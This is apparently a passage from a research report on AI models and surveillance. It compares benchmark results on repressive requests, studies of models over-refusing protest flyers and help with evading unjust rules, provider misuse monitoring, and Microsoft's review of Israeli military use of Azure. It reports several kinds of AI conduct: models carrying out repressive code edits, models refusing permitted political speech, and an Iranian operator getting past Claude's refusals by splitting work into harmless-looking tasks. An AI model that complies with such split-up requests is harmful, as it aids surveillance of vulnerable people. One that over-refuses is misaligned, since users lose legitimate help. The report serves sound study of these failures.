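| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

One of the new levels splits a repressive project across several coding requests. Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 scenarios at this level, and GLM 5.2 resisted in one of 21. Another level hides the harmful purpose in a data file. At that level, Fable 5 resisted in all 21 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in 12 of 24.

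Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 71.4% of the new multi-request scenarios, although it had complied with almost all the single edits in March. The new level may just be easier, perhaps because several requests reveal more than a single request does. The post gives no figures for the original code level, so it doesn't show that the best models have learned to notice what code is for. Its figures also need checking against the leaderboard. Llama 4 Maverick reportedly refused every direct request yet scored 0% overall, which is possible only if the overall score leaves out direct requests.

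Claude's scores also warrant caution because Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun using his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. A model trained on a set of scenarios may score well on them only because it has learned those scenarios, so Hall wants new ones to stay secret. Claude's results on the withheld set suggest that it learned something more general, though the withheld scenarios may resemble the published ones.

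Tests by independent researchers would help, but some of these projects are very small. DystopiaBench, which tests whether gradual pressure can make models carry out harmful directives, has a single maintainer, who wrote in a funding appeal on Manifund that the project had been self-funded so far. Without more money, they expected to test fewer models and repeat the tests less often.

### SocialHarmBench

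*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests about seven kinds of political harm, including 98 about surveillance. The requests cover 34 countries and events from the 1830s to the present. The researchers scored AI models' answers with the HarmBench classifier, a program that judges whether an answer carries out the harmful request.

The eight models date from 2023 to mid-2025, so all are now old. The table compares their answers on surveillance with those on war crimes, with percentages rounded to whole numbers.

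| Model | Surveillance requests fulfilled | War crimes requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 22% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 30% |

Every model helped more often with surveillance than with war crimes, even though the researchers had tried to remove any request that could have an innocent purpose. That pattern is more useful today than the individual rates. The paper's combined scores are best ignored, because Mistral's 27.7% is lower than its score in each of the seven categories, which is impossible for an ordinary average.

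The five models that performed worst on surveillance all have downloadable weights, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are more vulnerable. But those five are also small, while the three hosted models were among their companies' main products, so size or the amount of safety training could explain the gap. Kimi K3's later score on Hall's test suggests that a model with open weights can refuse about as reliably as a hosted one.

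However, an open-weight model's refusals are much easier to remove. When the researchers trained the five open-weight models further on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose above 90% for nearly every model and subject. Kimi K3's resistance would similarly do little to stop an agency with the skill to retrain it.

Neither SocialHarmBench nor Hussain's study has a category for forced displacement. Some of their requests are related, such as planning the logistics of internment or finding undocumented immigrants, but there are too few to estimate how often models comply with them.

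### Why the results for ChatGPT differ

Hall and Hussain tested ChatGPT within weeks of each other. The main reason their results differ is probably the wording of the requests. Hall's direct requests state a repressive aim, while many of Hussain's describe an engineering task, such as matching faces across many cameras. Two comparisons support this explanation.

The first comes from Hall's test, in which the same models that resisted his direct requests complied when the task was to edit code. The second uses the HarmBench classifier, which Hussain also ran on her answers. By its scoring, ChatGPT fulfilled 57.4% of her plain requests, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fulfilled only 16% of SocialHarmBench's surveillance requests. Because the scoring program was the same, the difference must come from the requests or the models, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI's safeguards weakened that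 much in two years. Hussain's requests included technical tasks that could be innocent, which SocialHarmBench leaves out.

Wording can't fully explain the difference, because ChatGPT also gave Hussain substantive help with some openly repressive requests, including the one about the protest movement. The two also tested different products. Hall selected GPT-5.4 and gave it no standing instructions, while Hussain used the website without logging in and may have been given a smaller, cheaper model.

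Hall and Hussain also score answers differently. If a model declines the worst part of a request but explains the rest, Hall's judges could give the answer a 4, which counts as resistance, while Hussain could count it as help. This difference probably matters less than the wording of the requests, since the HarmBench classifier's overall rate for the answers she collected (61.5%) was close to her own. A researcher could settle the question by putting Hussain's requests to GPT-5.4 and scoring the answers by both methods, but nobody appears to have done so.

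For the vendor in the ministry example, Hussain's plain requests and Hall's code tests are better guides than Hall's direct requests, because officials have no reason to announce a repressive purpose. But even these tests mostly cover requests to design, explain or program something, whereas the ministry's officials would ask the model to translate letters and search files. A model that refuses to design a surveillance system may still do those tasks as part of one.

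### When models refuse the people at risk

Making models more cautious has drawbacks, including for people who oppose repressive governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies. The Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asked each model for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, all of which punish such criticism, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

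All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. The gap appeared only in requests for flyers and poems. When the Board asked for opinions about the same governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They also refused more than 90% of requests for material about violence, whichever country was involved.

The gap between the two groups of countries also varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 16% about the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 30% and 0%. GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. Developers can evidently avoid the gap, although some of the models without one may just be more permissive overall.

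The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and the models' own explanations are little help. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that it did not write protest material about any political leader, yet it produced a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the Board asked. Restrictive laws can't be the full explanation, because Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

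Some refusals mentioned risks to the user, which could be a reason to refuse, since a flyer against the Saudi crown prince can put its author in prison. But the risk is much smaller for someone organising a protest in Australia, and someone organising one in Riyadh can probably assess it better than the model can.

Comparisons between countries leave many other differences uncontrolled, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept the request the same and changed only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful demonstration in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship had found the same emphasis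 on collective action. Organisers are also the people whom protest surveillance is used to identify, so a model with this pattern of refusals withholds help from the group that needs protection.

#### Help with evading unjust rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied a broader form of the same problem. They used a model to write 1,290 requests from people who wanted to get round a rule made by a government, employer, landlord or other authority. In most cases there was a good reason not to obey, such as an illegitimate authority, an unjust rule or a rule applied unfairly. The rest involved fair rules, as a control.

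The requests went to 18 model versions from seven families. The models gave usable advice on evading the bad rules in 24.6% of cases and the fair ones in 4.2%, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. In the other 75.4% of bad-rule cases, they refused or avoided the request. Part of the reason is that evading a rule can require dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer. But even when a request needed no such knowledge, the models declined 59.6% of the time.

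The headline figure overstates how often people got nothing useful, because sympathetic answers that referred the user to a lawyer also counted as declining. The classification seems sound, since two human reviewers agreed closely with the model judge about which answers gave help. However, the cases were artificial, and the researchers kept only those with an obvious injustice.

Pattison and colleagues report that models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in more than half of their refusals. The judge tended to find such reasoning more often than the human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower. Models that helped more often did not necessarily have better judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones.

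GPT-5.4 was tested in both this study and Hall's. Its various versions helped between 7.7% and 10.8% of the people who faced a bad rule, while in Hall's test it carried out almost all the edits to repressive code. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but a plausible explanation is that a government seldom has to ask for help breaking a rule, because it can write the rules, while someone trying to stay off its lists often does. A model that treats rule-breaking as the main sign of danger will therefore tend to help the government and refuse the individual.

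### Whether a model should judge lawful work

Hall gives both sides of the debate over whether models should resist such requests at all. On one view, a model is ordinary technology and its users decide what it is for. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from a city trying to improve its services or from a state that punishes dissent, and the model can't distinguish the two. A model that refused everything that might be misused would be useless for most government work. Democracies already control their officials through elections and courts, and a company whose model turns down an elected government's requests is putting its own judgement above theirs.

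This argument is convincing when the model has no way to infer the purpose, as when it transcribes an intercepted call. It is much weaker for Hall's code tests, in which the model was working on files that made the purpose clear. The argument also depends on elections and courts to restrain officials, but several of the governments in the documented cases face no meaningful check from either.

The opposing view is that developers have already decided the matter. OpenAI's Model Spec listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that its models should never facilitate. An OpenAI model that repairs a database used to punish people for attending unauthorised protests arguably breaks a rule its developer published. The model can follow that rule without forming political opinions. A government that objects to the rule can choose another supplier, as it can when it objects to a limit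 in a contract.

That is the better argument for the clear cases, but it holds only where the rules apply. It is debatable whether fixing one fault in a large system counts as facilitating what the system does. Some of Hall's scenarios involve a company that mistreats its critics, which a rule about persecution may not cover. Some government customers also have separate terms. His resistance rates therefore do not measure how often models obey their makers' rules. Measuring that would require comparing each scenario with the rules that applied to each model.

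Hall's position lies between the two. He thinks models at present "cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to" and that developers should fix this first. Laws and contracts, in his view, should then settle what a model does when it notices a repressive purpose. But his test shows only that the models did not object. They may have recognised the purpose and carried on because their task was to fix a fault. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their study, where models could tell criticism from organising but did not always base their refusals on that distinction.

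Testers could investigate this by asking the model, after it has made the change, what the code is for. If it answers correctly, the developer has to change what the model does with that knowledge. Otherwise, the developer has to teach it to recognise such systems.

A model can also do the work and raise an objection. In one of Hall's scenarios, Claude made the requested change but flagged a "significant concern". That may be the most sensible response when an institution's work is lawful but open to abuse, since it leaves the decision to a person. But the warning achieves little if only the official who ordered the system sees it. It would also have to reach someone at the vendor or the developer who can ask the customer what the system is for.

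## Detecting misuse after release

A model's warning about code it is editing helps only if it reaches someone who can investigate. Providers can't rely on such warnings, so they also search for misuse with automated filters, account records and investigators. The amount of misuse they find depends on which customer activity they can see.

### How providers look for misuse

Most monitoring starts with *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible malware" and "harmless". Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each looking for a different kind of harm. When one flags something, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or, occasionally, stop it altogether. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes similar scanning for the Gemini models, with manual checks on projects that keep looking suspicious. It gives hate speech, harassment, sexually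 explicit material and dangerous content as examples of what the scans look for, none of which covers a request to translate a stranger's phone call.

A single request rarely reveals surveillance, so providers also examine whole accounts. In *hierarchical summarisation*, a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. Anthropic uses the method to look for cyber misuse and automated influence operations, but it would also suit detecting surveillance. For example, a month of summaries might show that an account had translated everything forty particular people wrote, even though each request looked ordinary.

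Investigators connect accounts through details they share, such as a payment card, an internet address or a registration email. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit node (a server through which a privacy service sends its customers' traffic) in two of its Chinese "stability maintenance" cases. That link is weak on its own because many unrelated people can use the same exit node. Language and working hours, two of the clues in Operation Peer Review, are weaker still. In June 2026, OpenAI also relied on vocabulary typical of China's police, but it could not establish which institution the users worked for.

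Some leads on misuse come from outside the developer. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya. Anthropic also follows hacker forums, social media and industry reports, and compares what it finds with its own records.

Employees can notice signs of misuse that a classifier would not. If a ministry asks an engineer to connect an address register, the engineer may learn more about the purpose from one phone call than software could from analysing many translations. Engineers in this position need a way to report what they learn without going through a manager whose bonus depends on the account.

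### Why surveillance is hard to spot

In one Iranian phishing and spyware operation, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the project into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The operator also used free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations.

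Users can also split work between suppliers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the malicious users it banned increasingly seemed to use several AI models, which means each supplier sees only part of the activity. Volume is an unreliable sign of misuse too. The contractor who had Claude score news for Chinese officials processed about 15 to 30 foreign articles a day, as a student or a small newsroom might.

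Providers often cannot tell from a request what it is for. "Which applicants come from this village?" could come from a caseworker or a removals officer, and the provider would need to know the user's department and the current law to tell them apart. Some operators did reveal their purpose. Several told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state, and one user disclosed being an information security officer for that state. Such careless users are the easiest to catch, so the published cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

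When misuse is rare, most of the accounts a provider flags can be innocent, the same problem agencies face when they search for dissidents. Suppose 40 of a provider's two million business accounts are doing surveillance. A classifier that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest produces 30 correct flags and about 4,000 wrong ones. Investigators could require a second sign, such as daily reports in a fixed template. If 60% of the surveillance accounts and 2% of the innocent ones show that sign, and the two signs are independent, 18 correct flags and about 80 wrong ones remain. Investigators can read all of these cases, but they will miss 22 of the 40 surveillance accounts.

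### From first signal to decision

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual order of work as detecting the activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone if the evidence allows, cutting off access, improving the safeguards and sharing the findings. With a government customer, attribution is easy because the ministry signed the contract, but it is difficult to establish what the ministry is doing.

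Suppose the vendor in the ministry example records usage totals but doesn't routinely read searches or files. Eighteen months after the sale, an automatic check shows that searches have risen from 4 to 30 per new case. A backlog, a wave of appeals or a training course could explain this, but the vendor decided before the sale that someone would review any such rise.

The reviewer begins with business records, which don't reveal applicants' personal accounts. She finds 35 new users from the removals department and a support request about how to connect the address register. She also learns from the news that parliament has just ended one group's right to stay. A backlog now seems a poor explanation, although nothing yet proves misuse.

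The vendor asks the ministry for a written explanation within five working days. In the meantime it blocks bulk exports and pauses the new accounts. Both steps are easy to undo, and caseworkers carry on as before. The ministry replies that removals officers were only checking whether particular people had appeals pending. The vendor can test this, because officers doing that would search by name or case number, not by region.

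If the contract allows it, two authorised reviewers then read 200 search queries from the new accounts, without opening the files behind them. They find that 140 are searches for people from the same region, which is enough to reject the ministry's explanation.

A manager outside the sales team makes the decision and records the evidence, the innocent explanations she considered and what would change her mind. She ends the removals department's access and limits every search to one assigned case, but lets caseworkers keep their translations. If the queries had matched the explanation, the reviewers would have restored access and deleted the sample.

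The developer of the underlying model could have done little of this, because it sees the ministry's requests mixed with those of the vendor's other customers, all under the vendor's account.

### What the provider can see in each setting

| Setting | What the provider can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Conversations, account details and links to other accounts | What the user does elsewhere, including with other models |
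| Business interface on standard settings | At OpenAI, most prompts and answers for up to 30 days, plus billing and usage | Often, who the customer's own users are |
| Service with no data retention | The result of an automatic check on each request, plus billing and usage | Earlier content, and so most patterns across requests |
| Customer-controlled cloud | At most, in OpenAI's design, the category and severity of an alert | The content behind the alert, unless the customer shares it |
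| Classified network | Whatever the government agrees to share; with Claude Gov, neither prompts nor risk scores | Usually the content, the users and the purpose |
| Downloaded weights | Public posts, leaks and tips from others | Everything done with a private copy |

OpenAI says it keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for its transcription and audio-translation services, even for business customers with no special privacy agreement. This gap matters a great deal when a customer transcribes intercepted calls. OpenAI can still count the minutes it bills, but an investigator who became suspicious in March would have no log of what the customer transcribed in February. If the customer later searched the transcripts with one of OpenAI's language models, that traffic would normally be logged.

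Developers may also monitor a foreign ministry less closely than a small shop. In most regions outside the United States, OpenAI offers local data storage only to customers on one of two settings, both of which keep nearly all their content out of the monitoring logs. Governments have good reasons to store sensitive files in their own country, so honest and dishonest ministries would both request local storage.

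When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may do the monitoring. Microsoft classifies harmful content on its Azure OpenAI service and looks for suspicious patterns of use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores and processes any prompts and answers it retains and does not share them with the outside companies that made the models. The developer may therefore know nothing about a customer the cloud company is investigating.

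### What remains possible with open weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can't inspect or recall a private copy. It still has some influence over other copies and future versions:

- Many customers use open-weight models on a cloud company's service. The host can monitor those accounts and close them, and the developer can tell it what to look for.
- If the licence forbids surveillance, the developer can threaten to sue a company that breaks it. This may stop a vendor with assets and a reputation, but probably not a foreign police force.
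- Download sites can remove versions that someone has adapted for surveillance, though this doesn't affect copies that people already have.
- The developer can refuse technical support and paid services, and can keep the weights of its next model private. The older model will keep working.

The developer also depends on others to learn of misuse. In the case of Operation Peer Review, for example, OpenAI found signs of a surveillance tool built on Llama in the activity of ChatGPT accounts, which Meta could not see. OpenAI noted that assessing the operation's impact would require information from several parties, including operators of open-source models. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that it won't detect misuse by a careful agency.

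### Inspecting content or keeping it private

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a provider can miss serious misuse if it checks each request separately and then discards it. In August 2026, Anthropic was requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI, however, said it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without retaining data.

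The case for keeping the content of requests is strong for surveillance, because the evidence is usually a pattern across many requests. A developer that deletes each day's requests cannot see that an account has followed the same forty people for a month. Those people also have a stake in whether the content is kept, and promising the customer confidentiality does not protect them from being tracked.

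Inspecting conversations can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If a provider keeps a ministry's requests, it holds another copy of any refugees' statements in them, which a thief could steal or another government could demand. Journalists and human rights groups use the same services, and a provider could mistake their notes on protests and killings for a police unit's. A provider that scans everyone's conversations for wrongdoing is also conducting mass surveillance, as this report defines it. Businesses have a more practical objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

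#### Designs that limit what staff can read

*Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations in bulk. Models extract features such as each conversation's topic, and software groups similar conversations into clusters that staff can browse. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio also instructs a model to remove personal details, drops clusters with few conversations or users, and has another model grade each summary for privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, so these steps do not guarantee privacy. Dropping small clusters protects individuals but can also hide a lone operator, such as the consultant in Mali. Clio is better suited to showing that a kind of misuse is spreading than to finding the person responsible.

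OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and can share content to appeal.

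Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems scan recent traffic and send flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them.

Alerting only the customer makes sense for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works badly when the customer, such as a government ministry, is the one misusing the service, because the ministry would learn privately what had attracted attention. Anthropic names offensive cyber work, biological work and stolen credentials as targets, so its system may not look for surveillance at all. OpenAI's design is better in that OpenAI also receives a signal, but it would have to act on a category and a severity score while the ministry held all the evidence and chose what to share.

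OpenAI can also return to human review for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then start keeping and reading the content that its classifiers flag for that customer. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to legitimate businesses but also gives a customer who is misusing the model time to leave.

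Little published evidence shows how well any of this works. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the endorsements in Anthropic's come from customers pleased with their privacy. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and related techniques can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse over a year, but that count doesn't show how many operations the company missed. Providers could hire a team to run invented surveillance projects in each setting, then publish the share that their monitoring caught.

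### What each response achieves

| Response | What it achieves | What remains if the customer moves to another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Corrects a careless customer, but shows a deliberate one what gave it away | Nothing |
| Restriction, such as one case per search | Blocks the harmful function and spares legitimate users | The customer has to rebuild the function elsewhere |
| Suspension | Gives the provider time to investigate, and is easy to reverse | A delay |
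| Termination | Ends the provider's part in the harm, but also its view of the operation | A delay and the cost of switching |
| Notice to authorities | May lead to an investigation or sanctions | The same, if the authority is independent of the customer |
| Notice to those at risk | Lets people get legal help, change how they communicate or leave | The same |

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some banned or frustrated users had switched to open-source models. Refusing a request may achieve even less than banning a user. When ChatGPT declined to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the user came back about two weeks later with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

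OpenAI could learn this only because the user still had access. A provider may therefore be tempted to leave an account open to gather evidence, but doing so risks helping an operation against real people. Waiting is defensible only if the provider can block the harmful work in the meantime and has set a date for deciding whether to close the account.

A ban hurts customers most when they depend on the product. One Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Without Claude, that office would have to rehire analysts or adapt its templates to another model. Adapting the templates is probably much quicker, so the ban may have set the office back by weeks rather than years. The Malian intelligence service lost even less, since its platform was already built. When developers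 share warning signs, as OpenAI did with Anthropic over Kenya, banned customers find it harder to move to another hosted service, but they can still switch to a model they download and run themselves.

Partial measures can be worthwhile with a government customer. Microsoft, for instance, disabled some services for an Israeli military unit without ending the whole relationship. Contract clauses tied to events the provider can observe make such steps easier to justify.

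Reporting misuse to the authorities is of little use when they are the customer. Anthropic shared its findings on Iranian tracking of US warships with government authorities, who had good reason to act on them, but Malian police would have had no such reason in the case of Lakana 360. A provider could instead approach a data protection regulator, a court or a United Nations body, depending on which is independent and able to act.

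Warning the people at risk is the only response in the table that protects them directly, even if the customer switches to another model. Anthropic's general account of its response to the surveillance cases covers bans, better detection and sharing information with partners and authorities, but doesn't mention warning people such as the ten whom Claude had named for "control". Caution may be justified, because a message from a foreign AI company could itself endanger someone, and the provider may know only a name. In the ministry example, the vendor could instead tell refugee lawyers, without identifying any applicant, that officials can search old case files by region. A confidentiality clause might forbid even that, so the vendor should negotiate an exception before signing the contract.

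## The external review of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military

The vendor's contract in the ministry example allowed it to read a sample of search queries. In 2025 Microsoft faced a similar suspicion about Israel's defence ministry but chose not to open any of the customer's content. It carried out two reviews using interviews and its own records, and the reviews had different results.

### Two reviews and a suspension

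After the Associated Press investigation of February 2025, employees and members of the public pressed Microsoft about its work for the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft (2025) answered that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft also said it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service or its AI code of conduct.

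In its May statement, Microsoft said it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply, or how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. It did not mention the content that the ministry kept on Azure, although it later explained that it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. A reader of the May statement could reasonably have assumed that the reviewers had checked the ministry's content on Azure.

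On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The reporters had spoken to 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. By their account, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and it aimed to use Azure to store "a million calls an hour".

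The documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. But dozens of army units bought Azure services, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three anonymous intelligence sources said that officers used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said that it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

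Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy, would examine what it called "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Microsoft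 had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, for one unit within the ministry.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published on 4 June 2026, added few facts. Covington had completed its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but did not report the ministry's answer.

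### What business records could show

Smith said the records under review included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft, Covington and the consultants did not open the ministry's content. Such records can still be informative. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* cites leaked documents in which translation and a large language model account for almost 75% of the ministry's usage, with speech services making up the rest. That mix could fit either an agency that turns foreign-language recordings into searchable text or an office that monitors foreign broadcasts.

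| Reported fact | Could business records support it? | What Microsoft has made public |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry stored large amounts of data in the Netherlands | Yes, through storage totals and invoices | It found evidence of storage use, but gave no volume |
| The ministry used AI services | Yes, through usage totals for each service | It found evidence of this and has named translation as one service it supplies |
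| Microsoft engineers helped build a separate area for Unit 8200 | Yes, through emails and project documents | No finding; it said in August 2025 that the unit had tested Azure's security |
| The files were recordings of Palestinians' calls | Only indirectly, for example if someone described them in an email | No finding |
| The archive covered millions of people | No, because a storage total does not show who is speaking | No finding |
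| Officers used the recordings to plan strikes | Hardly, unless someone had told Microsoft | In May 2025, no evidence of harm; nothing since |

Opening the files could have shown what the recordings contained and roughly how many people they covered, but not whether the military used them in deciding on strikes, because a recording doesn't show who listened to it or what they decided afterwards. Access logs might show that an officer played a call shortly before an attack, but only the military's own records or the officers themselves could explain any connection. The public evidence about the recordings' use in strikes still comes mainly from anonymous Israeli officers, and Covington's published findings neither strengthen nor weaken it.

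Smith justified the limit by citing Microsoft's commitment to its customers' privacy, which he said also had business value because customers need to trust the service. In this case, the rule protected the confidentiality of an intelligence agency but not of the people whose calls it had recorded and stored on Azure without their consent.

Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A compromise may have been possible, in which the ministry let a security-cleared examiner check a sample of files. Microsoft has not said whether it asked for this.

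Microsoft disabled the services on partial evidence, without proof of what the files contained, and left the ministry to show that its use was permitted. That is reasonable for a provider that won't read customers' content, since the customer can clear up the doubt much more easily.

### Why the reviews reached different results

Microsoft attributed the need for a second review to The Guardian's more precise allegations. This is partly convincing, because someone looking for "harm in Gaza" has to search a relationship with dozens of military units, while someone who knows the unit, the country and the type of file can start with a few accounts. But the AP had already reported the central allegation, that the military was processing the results of mass surveillance on Azure, three months before the May statement. The Guardian added the unit's name, the location of the data and a set of leaked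 Microsoft documents, which the first reviewers could in principle have found.

The reviews also covered different questions. Microsoft's main conclusion in May was about targeting and harming people, which business records could hardly have shown even if it had happened. Covington looked into whether a unit was storing intercepted calls, and storage shows up in invoices. Microsoft reported nothing about harm from the second review, so the two results don't conflict on that subject.

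In May Microsoft found no breach of its terms of service, but four months later it cut off services to enforce the same terms. It emphasised different parts of the terms each time. The May statement described a ban on uses that inflict harm or affect people in ways the law prohibits, while the August update and all later statements referred to mass surveillance of civilians. A reviewer checking for injuries and deaths might have seen a huge audio archive and thought it irrelevant. This is only a possible explanation, because Microsoft has not published the outside firm's report from the first review.

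Employees' answers to the reviewers may matter more. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the unit was storing, because the unit had told them it had run out of server space and the files were audio. If that is right, the people who interviewed dozens of employees for the first review did not interview these executives, did not ask the right questions or did not get full answers.

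Later events make the last possibility plausible. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down in May 2026 after the investigation, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft temporarily put the business under its French subsidiary. Microsoft's June summary does not mention any of these events.

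However, the summary includes a plan to change how Microsoft manages security clearances in some countries. Davies and Abraham (2026) explain in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* that the plan concerns employees whose clearances come from foreign governments. The law may bar these employees from telling Microsoft what they have learned about a customer, and an interview-based review can't overcome that restriction.

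### Where the recordings went

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a complaint against Microsoft with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the council alleges that the ministry began moving surveillance files from European servers to Israel on 7 August, one day after the Guardian report. It says Microsoft made this possible by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer at once, and only then announced its second review. The evidence includes screenshots from whistleblowers, purportedly from Microsoft's internal systems.

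Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. That may be true of Microsoft's own investigation, because its reviewers had ruled out listening to the recordings, and the invoices and emails they were using were not moved. But a regulator or court that could have demanded the recordings lost its best chance of getting them. Years earlier, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice and finance ministries had worried that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data.

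Disabling the storage did not end the archive either. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reproduces a Guardian report in which intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft later told The Irish Times that the customer eventually stored the data with another provider, which Microsoft did not name.

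The people in the recordings therefore probably gained little from the suspension, apart from any delay the move caused. It is unclear how hard it would have been for the unit to manage without any commercial cloud. Several sources told +972 Magazine that military servers alone could not hold so much data, but one said that buying servers and processors would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft.

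### Microsoft's reforms

When Covington had finished its fact-finding, Microsoft asked it how the company could improve its procedures. The June 2026 summary describes changes in five areas:

- Microsoft will strengthen its review of national security work before it signs a contract.
- It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically re-examine its policies on acceptable use and national security, for example when a project's scope changes or a conflict breaks out, and reconsider which events should trigger additional human rights checks.
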